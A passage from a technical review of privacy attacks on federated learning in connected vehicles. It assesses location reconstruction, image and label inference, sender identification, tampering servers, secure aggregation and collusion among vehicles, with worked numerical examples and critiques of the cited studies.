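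On the bus data, the distance between recovered and true positions fell from 734 with the general 2019 method to 264. A further version reduced it to 221, but it also used GPT-3.5, a language model, to suggest five likely next places from the positions already recovered. Roads and continuous movement therefore do not account for all of the improvement from 734 to 221.

The paper's comparison gives these distances without a unit. They are probably in metres, since the paper counts a location as leaked when the error is below 500 metres. However, some figures don't fit with the team's first paper. For the first training round on the bus data, the second paper reports an average error of 43 for the general method, while the first paper reports that the same method placed 78% of positions within 500 metres. If the other 22% were at least 500 metres off, the average error would be at least 110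 metres. The two papers may have used different runs or averaged differently. The relative improvement, almost two thirds without the language model, is easier to trust than the distances.

The first paper's version of the attack, which doesn't use a language model, also improved on the general method, placing 65% of the bus positions within 500 metres compared with 43%.

By round 50 of training, the general method's error had risen from 43 to 3,070, and that of the version with road knowledge from 17 to 1,563. The language model reduced the latter to 959. It helped most when the updates contained little information, so part of the accuracy in later rounds must come from predicting where buses usually go. Buses follow fixed routes, and a private car would often be harder to predict, except perhaps on a commute. GPT-4o, a more capable model, did not improve the attack further. The team suspects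 this was because GPT-4o was given instructions written for GPT-3.5.

The two teams disagree about how much the starting point matters. Bakopoulou and colleagues found that it made almost no difference while the model was still learning. Zheng and colleagues found in their first paper that starting from the previous position raised the success rate by at least 20%. Zheng's team used more complex models and limited the length of each search, which would make a good starting point more useful.

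Prior knowledge also helps an attacker when different data produce the same gradient. *Gradient Inversion in Federated Reinforcement Learning* (He and Anle, 2025) studies models that learn by trying actions and receiving rewards. For a car, a training record might contain its situation, its action, the reward and the situation that followed. Some of the records that match a gradient can be physically impossible, so the attack penalises those with implausible situations, rewards or movements. The paper proves that this narrows the set of possible records and reports successful recovery in driving tasks. The attacker in these tests already had 0.3% of the training data, which an outsider might struggle to obtain.

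### A curious roadside unit

*Communication-Efficient Private Federated Reinforcement Learning with Post-Quantum Authentication for Vehicular Networks* (Salehi, Aras and colleagues, October 2026) directly tests location privacy in a simulated network of 50 cars. The cars learned together which turns to take to avoid delays. Five cars started from each of ten road segments, and all drove to the same destination. They sent their updates over simulated short-range radio to one roadside unit, which combined them.

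The honest-but-curious roadside unit tried to infer which of ten segments each car started from. It compared each car's model with the shared model to see how training had changed the car's preferred turns, then chose the most likely segment, without reconstructing any coordinates. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

The main attacker trained a classifier on its own simulations, in which it knew where every car started. It did not know the starting point of any car in the target group. After 100 rounds, the classifier identified the starting segment of 91% of the cars in the target simulation, or about 46 of the 50. The attacker had received only 47% of the possible updates, because cars often failed to complete an exchange with the roadside unit.

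The attacker knew a great deal in advance:

- the road network and the common destination
- the structure of the learning model, and the shared model's parameters in each round
- the privacy method in use and its settings
- which updates came from the same car, even though the car appeared under a pseudonym

The attacker did not know the routes the cars took or the secret they shared for one of the privacy methods. Its simulations used the same roads and training set-up as the target and differed only in random variation. In a real city, an attacker would have to estimate the traffic and choose among far more than ten starting points, so 91% is probably close to a best case for this attack.

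It is more realistic to assume that updates from the same car can be linked, since operators need to do this to exclude cars that keep sending bad ones. Each simulated car also kept the same starting point throughout, much as a real car leaves the same home most mornings.

Linking explains why this attack improved with time while the reconstruction attacks became less effective. Its accuracy was 46% after 10 rounds, 77% after 50 and 91% after 100. A single late update may reveal little about one position, but many updates together can reveal a fact that stays the same. As the model improves, a home address is therefore less protected than the route of a single trip.

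Salehi and colleagues repeated the attack with two forms of differential privacy, which uses random noise to limit what can be learned from an update. In both, a car replaces each parameter with a single random bit whose odds depend on the parameter's value. In the first, each car draws its random numbers independently, and the attacker's accuracy after 100 rounds was 22%. In the second, pairs of cars coordinate their random numbers so that some of the noise cancels in the average, and accuracy was 30%. They ran each method only three times, and the results for the second varied widely, so the difference may be due to chance.

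Both methods kept the attacker close to chance for the first 50 rounds, at 11% and 15%. The attacker did better later by averaging each car's updates over many rounds, which cancels part of the noise. The formal privacy guarantee covers each upload separately, and a car that takes part for months would send many more than 100 uploads.

Another attacker had no simulations but knew the starting point of one car from each segment. It identified 69% of the remaining cars when no protection was used, and 12% and 13% with the two protection methods. Knowing these ten starting points was less useful than having a good simulation of the whole area, which an attacker could build without knowing any of the drivers.

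### Mixing in data from neighbours

A car that commutes along one avenue collects most of its data there, so its model becomes unusually accurate for that avenue. As one remedy, *A V2X-based Privacy Preserving Federated Measuring and Learning System* (Alekszejenkó and Dobrowiecki, 2024) proposes that cars exchange some of their raw measurements when they meet, then train on the mixture, to make their training data more alike.

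A test of the idea used pictures of handwritten digits in place of traffic data. For each of ten simulated cars, half the pictures showed the same digit, which represented the car's usual avenue. The server tried to identify this digit by checking which one the car's uploaded model recognised best. It was right for all ten cars without mixing, but for an average of only 1.1 with mixing, compared with 1.0 expected from guessing. With mixing, the shared model also came within 5% of the accuracy of central training after 143 rounds instead of 163.

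This shows that mixing defeats one simple test, but the server might still find a car's usual avenue in another way. Each car received 27 examples of every digit from each of the other nine cars. If it kept all its own data, its main digit would still make up about 38% of the mixture after one exchange, compared with 10% in an even collection. The server judged each model only by its best digit. It also did not combine evidence across rounds, although doing so made the roadside unit in the 2026 experiment so successful.

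Mixing also gives the neighbours raw records that they would not otherwise have. Alekszejenkó and Dobrowiecki assume that the link between two cars is trusted because it is direct, but securing the link does not hide the records from the car that receives them. A real record of an empty parking space shows that some car was there at a certain time, whereas a handwritten digit reveals nothing about a journey. Sending equal numbers of records from every avenue would hide which avenue the sender uses most, but would still show that the sender had been on them.

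The exposure also grows as cars meet repeatedly. In the experiment, a car sent 270 records to each of the others in every round, and training lasted 500 rounds, each representing a day. If it made a new selection of records each time, every other car would eventually receive more than 99% of its collection. Real commuters meet fewer of the same cars and collect new data every day, but a neighbour with the same working hours could still build up a detailed record.

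Whether the exchange improves privacy therefore depends on whether a driver has more reason to distrust the server or other drivers. It may suit a company fleet, whose cars already share an owner and could hide their routes from an outside server. Private cars would be giving their actual measurements to a changing group of strangers, whereas a single known server would have to infer those measurements from a model. Choosing more varied batches, as in the phone study, discloses nothing extra to other drivers.

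## What updates can reveal about drivers and camera images

Recovering a camera image from a model update is much harder than recovering a position, since even a small colour image, 224 pixels on each side, consists of about 150,000 numbers. But an observer may be satisfied with less than the whole image. It could try to find out:

- what a camera recorded, such as the driver's face or a passer-by's number plate (image reconstruction)
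- whether the vehicle trained on a particular record, such as a hospital trip the observer already knows about (membership inference)
- a general trait of the data, such as how often the driver uses a phone (property inference)
- which vehicle or driver produced the update, even after a change of pseudonym (identification)

An update can reveal whether particular data was used in training, or a driver's traits or identity, even if it can't be used to reconstruct a camera image. Inferring these facts takes less information than reconstructing an image, since the answer is often just yes or no.

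### When image reconstruction works

The attacker searches for an image in the same way as for a position. *Privacy Attack in Federated Learning is Not Easy* (Zhu, Huang and Xie, 2024) compared nine attacks on general image data. Many recovered clear images from a single gradient, but none was effective when participants trained on several batches before uploading, as they do in federated averaging. The best of the nine needed two extra layers at the front of the model, and these layers made training much worse.

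Larger batches make the search harder because many different sets of images have nearly the same average gradient. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves an upper limit on the reconstruction error, part of which grows with the square root of the batch size and of the number of pixels. Going from one image to 32 multiplies that part by about 5.7. This growth doesn't show that each image is reconstructed less accurately, because the limit applies to the total error over all pixels in the batch, which would grow at the same rate even if no single pixel got worse. The paper's experiments are better evidence, since reconstructions were poorer with larger batches and higher-resolution images.

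Guo and colleagues also found that a well-trained model leaks less than an untrained one, because different images produce more similar gradients after training. Batches in which many images have the same label are harder to attack for the same reason. This should make attacks harder in driver monitoring, where most images would have the label "safe driving".

The type of model can matter as much as the batch. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* tested attacks under conditions that strongly favoured the attacker: one image, one training step and the correct label. Of five modern image classifiers, only Swin-T leaked recognisable structure, and adding a second image to the batch reduced the result almost to noise. An older network, ResNet-18, leaked small images even from batches of 16, but only in one of two versions. Both were the same size, but they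 differed in whether normalisation, a step that rescales the values inside the network, came before or after the main operations.

The same study ran what it describes as the first test on object detectors, the models a car uses to find pedestrians and other vehicles. When trained in the usual way, the three detectors (YOLOv8-nano, RetinaNet and DETR) revealed at most a weak overall colour. YOLOv8-nano leaked faint outlines only when its normalisation used stored averages instead of values computed from the current image, which is not how engineers normally train it. The researchers attacked one image per setting, taken from COCO, a general photo collection. They chose images that seemed vulnerable, which makes the attack's failures more convincing, but one image per setting is too few to show how often a rare exception would leak.

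*Securing Data in Vehicles*, a review of connected-vehicle privacy, argues instead that reconstruction stays effective under practical conditions and could reveal private driving scenes. It relies on other publications for this claim, so the direct tests above deserve more weight. But none of those tests used cabin images. Gül, Tunuguntla and colleagues (2026), in *SecureDrive-FL*, trained on images of distracted drivers, but they tested poisoning and interception rather than reconstruction.

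### Generators and video

The negative results in *Practical Feasibility* do not cover attackers who use an image generator. The generator turns a short list of numbers into a realistic picture, so the attacker can search these lists instead of every possible combination of pixels. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) applies this idea to large image models that participants adapt by training a small set of added parameters. *GUIDE* (2025) strengthens attacks with denoising models, which learn to remove noise from images.

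Guo and colleagues object that searching a generator's inputs recovers the right kind of content but not the original image. For a cabin camera, the result might be a convincing picture of a driver holding a phone, but with someone else's face. An attacker would learn that the driver was holding a phone, but not what the driver looks like.

Cabin images could also be easier to attack than street scenes, because the seats, windows and camera angle are the same in every car of a given model. An attacker could photograph one car and know most of the picture in advance. This is an untested conjecture.

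Rasul, Alqobaisi and colleagues (2025), in *Images in Motion*, extended reconstruction to video, using surveillance footage from the UCF-Crime dataset. Their attacker is another participant that receives everyone's gradients, as a neighbouring car might in decentralised training. They shrank each frame from 240 by 320 pixels to 32 by 32 and trained on one frame at a time. The attack recovered the small frames, and enlargement software then sharpened them, in some tests using real frames from the same scene.

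The original frames had 75 times as many pixels as the small ones. Any detail the software adds comes from its own training images or from the genuine frames, so a sharpened face is poor evidence of who was there. Rasul and colleagues also tried a more common design, in which a pretrained network first condenses the frames into a list of features and the participants train only a classifier on those features. With this design, they could recover the frames only when the classifier was very simple.

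They conclude that video leakage is a viable threat. That conclusion is fair for a model that trains on tiny raw frames one by one, but a driver-monitoring system has little reason to train that way. Video is more vulnerable than single images in one respect, because successive frames are so alike that an attacker who recovers a few can fill in much of the rest.

### Servers that tamper with the model

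A malicious server can alter the model it sends out so that participants' updates reveal more. *Hear No Evil* (Wang and Li, 2025) reviews the known ways of doing this. Some attacks insert a new layer at the front of the model, but standard software reports an error or ignores parameters for layers that the participant's own model lacks. Others change only the parameters. The most advanced, SEER, trains the altered parameters together with a secret decoder and can extract one image from a batch of 512.

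Wang and Li found that the SEER attack depends on batch normalisation, which computes its scale from the current batch, and on participants taking a single local step. They consider batch normalisation outdated and rare in federated learning, but YOLOv8 still trains with it. A carmaker using such a detector should therefore rely on several local steps for protection.

Most reconstruction attacks leave the attacker unsure whether the result is right. A person can judge an image by eye, but not a row of speeds and pedal positions. Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026) remove this doubt in *No More Guessing*. In their attack, the server sets the model's first layer so that its units respond to different parts of the data, then uses an algebraic test to check whether a part contains only one record. If it does, the server can calculate that record exactly. The attack worked on large batches of general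 numerical data, such as census records, and of general images.

The attack requires the model's first layer to be fully connected, meaning that every unit receives every input. Camera models usually begin with a different kind of layer, but a model of speed and braking could well begin with a fully connected one. The attack also requires each participant to take a single training step on all its data and to accept the model unchecked. Ordinary federated averaging does not meet the first of these two conditions, and a vehicle that checked the model on board would not meet the second.

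Wang and Li describe several such checks. A vehicle can inspect the first layer for filters with one large value and almost nothing else, which pass the image on nearly unchanged. Before uploading, it can also compute the gradient of each of its training examples and divide the size of the largest by the sum of the others. A ratio above 1 is suspicious because one example then dominates the update. With four examples, equal gradients give a ratio of one third, while one gradient nine times as large as each of the others gives a ratio of 3.

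This ratio misses attacks designed to extract many examples at once, because no single gradient stands out. Wang and Li propose a statistical test of the model's parameters before training begins, and report that it also flags subtle changes like SEER's. If the test flags the model, the vehicle can skip the round and send no update. Guo and colleagues also recommend checking the model on arrival.

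The carmaker would normally supply the software that performs the check, and may also run the server. The check can therefore protect drivers from an intruder who has taken over the server or a roadside unit, but it offers little protection from a dishonest carmaker unless someone independent can inspect the software.

### Habits and labels

To infer a trait, an attacker can compute sample updates from its own data, some with the trait and some without, and train a classifier to tell them apart. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) describes this method. For a driver, the trait might be frequent night driving or harsh braking. The trait need not be something the model is meant to predict. In a test designed for *FedMeNF* (2025), for instance, the server uses images generated by each participant's model to try to tell whether that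 participant owns a saloon, an SUV or a coupé.

Labels are easier to infer than most traits because they affect the last layer of the model directly. Suppose a driver-monitoring model gives an image probabilities of 0.7 for safe driving, 0.2 for a phone call and 0.1 for drinking, and the correct label is "phone call". The gradient for each output is its probability, minus 1 if the label is correct. The three gradients are then 0.7, −0.8 and 0.1, and the only negative one identifies the phone call. For a batch, Zhu and colleagues give a formula for counting the images with label $c$:

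$$N_c = \sum_i p_{i,c} - \sum_i g_{i,c}$$

Here $p_{i,c}$ is the probability the model gives to label $c$ for image $i$, and $g_{i,c}$ is the corresponding gradient. If the probabilities for "phone call" add up to 2.5 and the gradients to −1.5, the batch contains 2.5 − (−1.5) = 4 images with that label. The server can see the summed gradients but has to estimate the probabilities. Some methods estimate them less accurately as the model improves, but Zhu and colleagues describe a newer method that also works on well-trained models, and another that handles several local steps.

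These methods come from research on general image classification. If they were applied to driver monitoring, they could show how often a driver phoned, texted or drank at the wheel without recovering any images. An insurer would probably find those counts more useful than the images.

Models that predict a number, such as a car's remaining range, are open to a related attack in which someone who knows part of a record infers the rest. *Attribute Inference Attacks for Federated Regression Tasks* (2024) found that inferences from the shared final model were at least as accurate as those from the best existing passive attack on gradients. Inferences could be up to 30 percentage points more accurate with access to the model a participant would get by training only on its own data, so the paper's attack first approximates that model from the updates. This is a reason for caution with the personalised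 range models that the AECC trial favoured, because the more closely a model fits one driver, the more important it is to keep the personalised part in the car.

### Membership of a known record

Models tend to fit the examples they were trained on better than new ones, and membership inference uses this difference to infer whether a record was in the training data. The attacker runs a known record through the model and checks how confident or accurate the prediction is. *The Federation Strikes Back* (2024) explains that the attacker can train imitation models ("shadow models") on its own data to learn how predictions differ for records used in training. Xie and colleagues give the example of a model trained on the trips of drivers with a serious illness, where showing that someone's trip was in the training data reveals that person's illness.

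The measurement closest to driving comes from wearable motion sensors. *Private Data Leakage in Federated Human Activity Recognition for Wearable Healthcare Devices* (2024) reports that a server inferred membership in the training data with 92% accuracy on five public datasets. A car's motion sensors produce similar signals, but the figure may not apply to driving because the datasets record activities such as walking and climbing stairs.

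*FedMIA* (Zhu et al., 2025) improved on earlier attacks by pooling updates from all participants over many rounds. The other participants' updates are useful because they show how the model treats a record those participants did not train on. The attack still worked against various defences and when participants had very different data, as vehicles do.

Safety measures can make this leak worse. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that models trained to withstand manipulated inputs, such as altered road signs, are particularly vulnerable to membership inference, and that more robust models leak more.

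*Source Inference Attacks* (2023) showed that an honest-but-curious server in federated learning could estimate which participant had trained on a known record, whether participants shared gradients, parameters or predictions. If such a server had a photograph of a street incident from one car's camera, it might be able to work out which car took it. Because the server must already have the photograph, membership and source inference threaten people about whom someone already has a suspicion or a record, but are a poor way to search a whole fleet for secrets.

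### Which vehicle sent the update

Akarma, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning*, tested whether a server can recognise the sender of an update. The server recorded updates from ten participants for eight rounds, trained classifiers on them, and used the classifiers to identify who sent each update in rounds 9 to 20. Three classifiers were right almost every time, whereas guessing would be right 10% of the time. The paper concludes that an edge server could identify connected vehicles from their updates alone.

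The data do not support such a broad conclusion. They come from 30 people with motion sensors doing six everyday activities, and Akarma and colleagues describe them as a stand-in for vehicle data. Each participant in the training had recordings with a different mix of activities, not the recordings of one person, so the classifiers may have recognised only the mix. The equivalent for vehicles would be distinguishing a motorway commuter from a delivery driver, which is much easier than distinguishing two commuters on the same road.

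In the same paper, clipping, which shrinks any update above a set length, cut the attacker's accuracy from almost 100% to 12.7%. This is hard to explain, because the attacker had already rescaled all updates to the same length, so clipping should have removed nothing the attacker was using. Clipping also affects later rounds of training, but that seems unlikely to account for so large a fall. Until someone repeats the experiment, clipping alone is not a safe defence.

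*Fingerprint Attack* (2023) also supports the basic finding, using text data. An intermediary removed the senders' names and shuffled the updates before passing them to a server training a language model, but the server could still group the updates by sender. For vehicles, this suggests that changing pseudonyms between rounds may not stop a server from linking a car's updates. Salehi and colleagues assumed such links when they inferred where simulated cars started their journeys.

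An update identifies a vehicle's data but not necessarily a person. If a couple share a car, one update combines their trips, and neither study tested whether a server could separate them. If a car has only one regular driver, no other regular driver's trips obscure theirs.

### The driver data most at risk

Camera images are the least exposed kind of data when a carmaker trains a current model with dozens of images per batch and several local steps, and its server follows the protocol. This is because a street scene influences few updates, while a driver's usual roads and habits influence nearly all of them. The places a driver visits regularly are probably most at risk, and they are the only driver data whose leakage researchers have measured in simulated vehicle training. Distraction labels and driving style come next, judging by results from other fields.

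If the server tampers with the model, numerical driving records may be more at risk than images, because the server can recover the records exactly and confirm that they are correct. Pedestrians and cyclists, who never agreed to take part, appear mainly in camera images, so federated learning probably protects them better than it protects the driver.

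## How colluding vehicles can expose another vehicle's data

Most of the privacy attacks described so far start from a single vehicle's update. If the server learns only the sum of several updates, it cannot tell which vehicle contributed what. Colluding vehicles can undo this protection because they know their own updates and can subtract them from the sum.

Suppose five vehicles take part in a round, and their values for one parameter add up to 12. If four of them collude and their own values add up to 9, they can work out that the fifth vehicle's value is 12 − 9 = 3. If only three collude, with values that add up to 7, they learn only that the two honest vehicles' values add up to 5, which could be 3 and 2 or 10 and −5. Four colluders can repeat the subtraction for every parameter to obtain the fifth vehicle's complete update and whatever it reveals about places and habits.

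The colluders don't need the server's help, because the server sends the averaged model back to everyone. Byrd, Mugunthan and colleagues (2022) note in *Collusion Resistant Federated Learning with Oblivious Distributed Differential Privacy* that all participants but one can subtract their own contributions from this average, which leaves the remaining participant's contribution. In the example, the average is 2.4, and multiplying it by five gives the same total of 12. With federated averaging, the colluders would also need the sample counts, which set the weights.

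Nobody appears to have published a measurement of colluding vehicles recovering another vehicle's update from vehicular data. The evidence for this threat comes from proofs and from simulations with general images and census records. The subtraction itself is exact for any kind of data, so it needs no experiment. Researchers who design vehicular systems take collusion into account. Islam and Zulkernine's survey cites several secure-aggregation schemes for vehicles, as well as VeCoSA-FI, a protocol described as collusion-resistant in its paper's title.

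### Secure aggregation with three vehicles

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn the sum of the updates but no single update. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017) described a widely used version, designed for mobile phones, in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*. Every pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One of the two adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel when the server adds everything up. Vehicle $u$ with update $x_u$ sends:

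$$y_u = x_u + \sum_{v > u} s_{u,v} - \sum_{v < u} s_{v,u} \pmod R$$

Here $s_{u,v}$ is the mask that vehicles $u$ and $v$ share, and mod $R$ means that numbers wrap around at $R$, like the hours on a clock. The wrapping makes every masked value equally likely, whatever the update was.

In an example with three vehicles, A, B and C hold the values 2, 1 and 3, and numbers wrap around at 100. A and B share the mask 41, A and C share 77, and B and C share 15.

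- A sends 2 + 41 + 77 = 120, which wraps to 20.
- B sends 1 − 41 + 15 = −25, which wraps to 75.
- C sends 3 − 77 − 15 = −89, which wraps to 11.

The server adds 20, 75 and 11 to get 106, which wraps to 6, the true sum. For a weighted average, each vehicle multiplies its parameters by its number of samples, then masks and sends both the product and the number of samples. With the earlier sample counts of 100, 300 and 600, the server would get totals of 2,300 and 1,000, and dividing them gives the same average as before, 2.3.

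A real model needs a mask for every parameter. To avoid sending each other all these masks, two vehicles agree on a short seed, which both expand into the same series of random-looking numbers. They agree on the seed by exchanging public keys through the server, which cannot work out the seed from those keys.

*Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) explains that masks alone fail as soon as one participant drops out. If C drives out of range before sending its masked value of 11, the server has 20 + 75 = 95, although the actual values of A and B add up to only 3. The extra 92 comes from the masks that A and B share with C.

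The server could ask A and B for the seeds they share with C, but they might drop out before answering. Each vehicle therefore splits its private key into shares at the start and distributes them among the participants. Any $t$ shares can rebuild the key, but fewer than $t$ reveal nothing about it. If $t$ is two, the server can rebuild C's key from the shares held by A and B, recompute 77 and 15, and subtract them.

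This repair can expose C's value if C's message, 11, is only late and arrives after the server has rebuilt C's key. The server can then compute 11 + 92 = 103, which wraps to C's value, 3. A dishonest server could do the same by pretending that C had dropped out.

Bonawitz and colleagues solve this by having each vehicle add another, private mask that it shares with no other vehicle, and split that mask's seed into shares. If C's private mask is 50, C sends 61, and removing the masks it shares with A and B leaves the server with 53. The server may request shares of a vehicle's key if the vehicle dropped out, or shares of its private seed if its update arrived. An honest vehicle never provides both for the same vehicle.

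Once the server has rebuilt a vehicle's key, the vehicle needs a new one before it can safely take part again. In *Aggregation Service for Federated Learning*, Zheng, Lai and colleagues (2022) propose a design that keeps the keys of dropped-out participants secret. This would suit vehicles because they often lose contact.

### How many colluders the protocol tolerates

A lying server could tell some vehicles that the target has dropped out and others that it has not, to try to collect both kinds of shares. To prevent this, the vehicles first sign the server's list of participating vehicles, and they hand over shares only if at least $t$ vehicles have signed the same list. To collect both kinds, the server would therefore need $t$ signatures on a list that includes the target and $t$ on one that omits it.

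An honest vehicle signs one list, but a colluder will sign both. With $n$ vehicles, of which $c$ collude, the server can collect at most $(n - c) + 2c = n + c$ signatures. The target is safe if

$$2t > n + c$$

Bonawitz and colleagues set $t$ just above two thirds of $n$, which lets the protocol withstand a server that colludes with just under a third of the participants. With ten vehicles, $t$ is 7. The protocol then withstands collusion with three vehicles, because $2t = 14$ is more than $n + 3 = 13$, but not with four, because $n + 4$ is also 14. Up to three vehicles may also drop out, and the sum always includes updates from at least four honest vehicles.

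If the server and fewer than $t$ colluding vehicles follow the protocol and only pool what they see, they are guaranteed to learn nothing beyond the sum of the other vehicles' updates. In a small group, however, that sum may reveal a single vehicle's update. *LightSecAgg* (2021) illustrates the protocol with three users, of whom one may be curious and one may drop out. If an honest user drops out, the sum covers only the curious user and one other, so the curious user can subtract its own update to find the other's, even though the cryptography has worked as designed and revealed only the sum.

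Better cryptography cannot remove this problem. If a protocol reveals the exact sum of the updates, colluders who know all but one of them can subtract those from the sum to recover the last, however well the protocol hides individual updates. An honest vehicle is safe only if the sum includes at least one other honest update, or if the published result is not exact. Later work such as *Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* greatly reduces each participant's computation and communication, but it also assumes that the attacker controls only a fixed fraction of the participants.

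The number of colluders is meaningful only if each participant is a separate vehicle. Bonawitz and colleagues warn that if identities can't be trusted, a server could pose as every other participant and receive all the shares of the target's key. They therefore rely on an independent authority that ties each key to one participant.

Vehicles already have certificates, but one car may hold several valid pseudonyms. Khodaei and Papadimitratos (2020), in *Cooperative Location Privacy in Vehicular Networks*, assume that a secure chip in each car allows only one pseudonym to be active at a time. Allowing one usable credential per vehicle would prevent a single car from posing as several, but it would not stop an attacker who owns several cars or controls them through malware.

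### A server that chooses the group

The one-third limit applies to the vehicles in a single round, which the server usually chooses. Nguyen, Thai and colleagues (2022) describe in *Blockchain-based Secure Client Selection in Federated Learning* how a server can exploit this. Even if only a small part of a fleet colludes, the server can fill a round with the target and colluders, who share their updates with it. It then subtracts these from the sum to recover the target's update. Some secure-aggregation protocols need several participants, so the server cannot always select the target alone, but the others may be Sybil identities it has created.

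*XFED* (2026) argues that poisoning attackers cannot reliably sustain large-scale collusion in practice, because they need a control server and the whole attack can fail if any part of their system is compromised. This objection is weaker for attacks on privacy. Poisoning attackers have to agree on what to send before each upload, whereas vehicles that only want to expose another vehicle's update can record their own updates and the averaged models, then pool these records months later. They would still have to be in the same group as that vehicle.

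To prevent the server from arranging this, Nguyen and colleagues make the selection of participants random and verifiable. Each participant combines its secret key with a public random number from a blockchain, and the result decides whether it takes part. Others can verify the result with the participant's public key, but cannot predict it. The random number must be unknown when participants register their keys. In a simpler scheme that used only the registered keys and the round number, colluders could register last and choose keys that favoured them.

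Random selection protects a target best when there are many candidates. If 10 of 50 participants collude and each round has six members, the chance that a selected target is grouped with five colluders is about 1 in 7,600. The chance rises to 1 in 126 if five colluding cars gather near a roadside unit that has ten cars in range, including the target, and the unit picks the target and five others at random. If only the target and the five colluders are in range, random selection offers no protection because the unit has to pick all six.

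Even if a large city has only ten dishonest cars, five of them may make up most of a group at one junction. A safe system would therefore need to limit the share of colluders in each group, which is harder than limiting it across the whole fleet.

### Comparing sums from different rounds

A server without accomplices can also estimate a vehicle's update by running one round with the target and another with the same group minus the target. The remaining participants train on the same data, so their updates change little, and the difference between the two sums is roughly the target's update. If the five vehicles in the opening example produce a sum of 12, and the four without the target produce 9.1 in the next round, the server estimates the target's value as 2.9 instead of the true 3.

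Nguyen and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They divided the photographs among 50 clients, about 1,000 each, and selected six clients per round. After 100 rounds, when the model had stopped improving, the server ran the two rounds it would compare. It then used the estimated model to infer whether given photographs were in the target's training data. These inferences were right 74.3% of the time on average and 92% for the most exposed category, compared with 50% for guessing.

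The test favoured the server because each client's data stayed the same and the model had almost stopped changing. A car that has driven somewhere new between two rounds would send a different update, making the comparison less reliable. Verifiable random selection would also prevent the server from choosing two groups that differ only by the target, though the server could still use differences that arise by chance.

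*Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz, 2023) uses these chance differences. The server in this attack follows the protocol and chooses participants at random, so nobody can detect the attack. Suppose A, B and C take part in training two at a time, and the server learns that A + B = 3, A + C = 5 and B + C = 4. No single sum reveals a value, but together they give A = (3 + 5 − 4) / 2 = 2, and then B = 1 and C = 3.

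Real updates vary from round to round, so these equations hold only approximately, and estimating every parameter would let many small errors accumulate. Kerkouche and colleagues instead look for one property, such as whether a client trained on a particular image. The server uses its own data to train a detector that turns an update into a single score for this property. Because the score is a weighted sum of the update's values, the score of the combined update is the sum of the clients' scores, so the server needs to estimate only one number per client in each round.

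The simulation ran for 300 rounds with 50 clients, ten of them selected at random each round. The clients trained on pictures of handwritten digits, clothing or everyday objects and animals, and the server kept a tenth of the training pictures for its detector. Five clients had the property in question. They either had trained on a chosen picture or were deliberately damaging the model, by reversing their updates or by training to increase its error.

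The study reports F1 scores, which fall when the server misses clients or accuses the wrong ones. A server that found four of the five clients and wrongly accused one other would score 80%, while one that accused all 50 would score about 18%. The new method's lowest score across the tests was 69%, compared with 56% for an earlier method that reconstructs whole updates. In one test of whether clients had trained on the chosen picture, the earlier method briefly reached 83%, while the new one peaked at 79%.

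The new method needed about 100 rounds to become reliable, two for each client. Any such method needs at least as many rounds as there are clients. In a test of detecting clients that trained to increase the error, the earlier method's score fell from 100% with 50 clients to 21% with 200. The new method's score also fell, but by less. Clients with more pictures were also harder to expose, because each picture had less influence on the update.

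Kerkouche and colleagues' conclusion that secure aggregation gives very limited privacy in practice is too strong for a large fleet. If an attack still needed two training rounds per participant, it would take about 20,000 rounds against a fleet of 10,000 cars, but only about 60 against thirty commuters who regularly pass the same roadside unit.

The server must also know who took part in each round. Unlinkable pseudonyms could hide this, but the links that Liu and Papadimitratos use to exclude dishonest vehicles would also let the server compare sums. Secure aggregation would make their defence harder to apply, because it hides the individual updates that the defence examines. Kerkouche and colleagues' method could partly replace such checks, since it also identifies clients that damage the model.

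### Why roadside groups are easier to attack

A roadside unit can combine updates only from vehicles that are in range and able to take part. Currently, about 4% of new cars in China have the direct radio needed to take part, so a unit with 50 new cars in range would have only about two participants. If one of the two colludes, it can expose the other's data.

Passing traffic also changes the group constantly. Five cars may take part while they wait at a traffic light, and one may leave before the next round. If the other four take part again, the unit has the pair of sums it needs without choosing the participants. Such changes may be common at a unit on a quiet road, though the waiting cars must stay in contact long enough to complete both rounds.

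One protection is a minimum group size, which Bonawitz and colleagues' protocol enforces by stopping if fewer than $t$ participants remain. The minimum has to allow for colluders. If up to three may be present, at least five vehicles must contribute so that at least two are honest. In light traffic, a strict minimum would often stop training.

Even when every group meets a minimum size, comparing two sums can expose one vehicle's update. If a roadside unit publishes the sum of ten updates and then the sum of nine of them, subtracting the second from the first reveals the remaining update. Vehicles at several roadside units could mask their updates together, so that only the sum across all the units is visible. This would make the group larger and changes in its membership harder to exploit, but more vehicles would have to exchange keys before driving away.

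### Noise that colluders cannot subtract

When all the other vehicles collude against one honest vehicle, the remaining protection is to make the sum of the updates inexact. Each vehicle could add random noise to its own update, but the colluders would subtract their noise along with their updates. Only the honest vehicle's noise would remain, and it has to be small so that the vehicles' combined noise doesn't spoil the model.

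Byrd and colleagues designed a protocol in which participants add noise jointly. Each participant receives two disguised noise values from every other participant and secretly adds one from each pair to its update. A participant does not know how much noise it has added, and the senders do not know which values it chose, so colluders cannot subtract the noise exactly.

According to the paper, if all but one of $n$ participants collude, the noise left on the honest update is $n - 1$ times as large as with earlier methods. This calculation adds up the average sizes of the noise terms, but independent random terms partly cancel, so the noise should grow roughly with the square root of the number of colluders. With thousands of participants, it would still protect the update much better than one vehicle's own noise.

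Byrd and colleagues tested the protocol in a simulation where 5,000 clients learned to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Colluding clients that tried to estimate the noise did little better than those that ignored it. The protocol would need changes before vehicles could use it, because the model had only about 100 parameters and the protocol assumes that no client drops out.

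Coordinated noise can also be easier to remove. In Salehi and colleagues' method with paired cars, one car could collude with the roadside unit by revealing the pair's shared secret, which would probably weaken the other car's protection.

### Collusion without a server

In decentralised training, a single neighbour can read a vehicle's model, but colluding neighbours can learn more by pooling the models they receive. If a car meets each neighbour only briefly, each may receive just one version of its model, but together they could collect a long series of versions.

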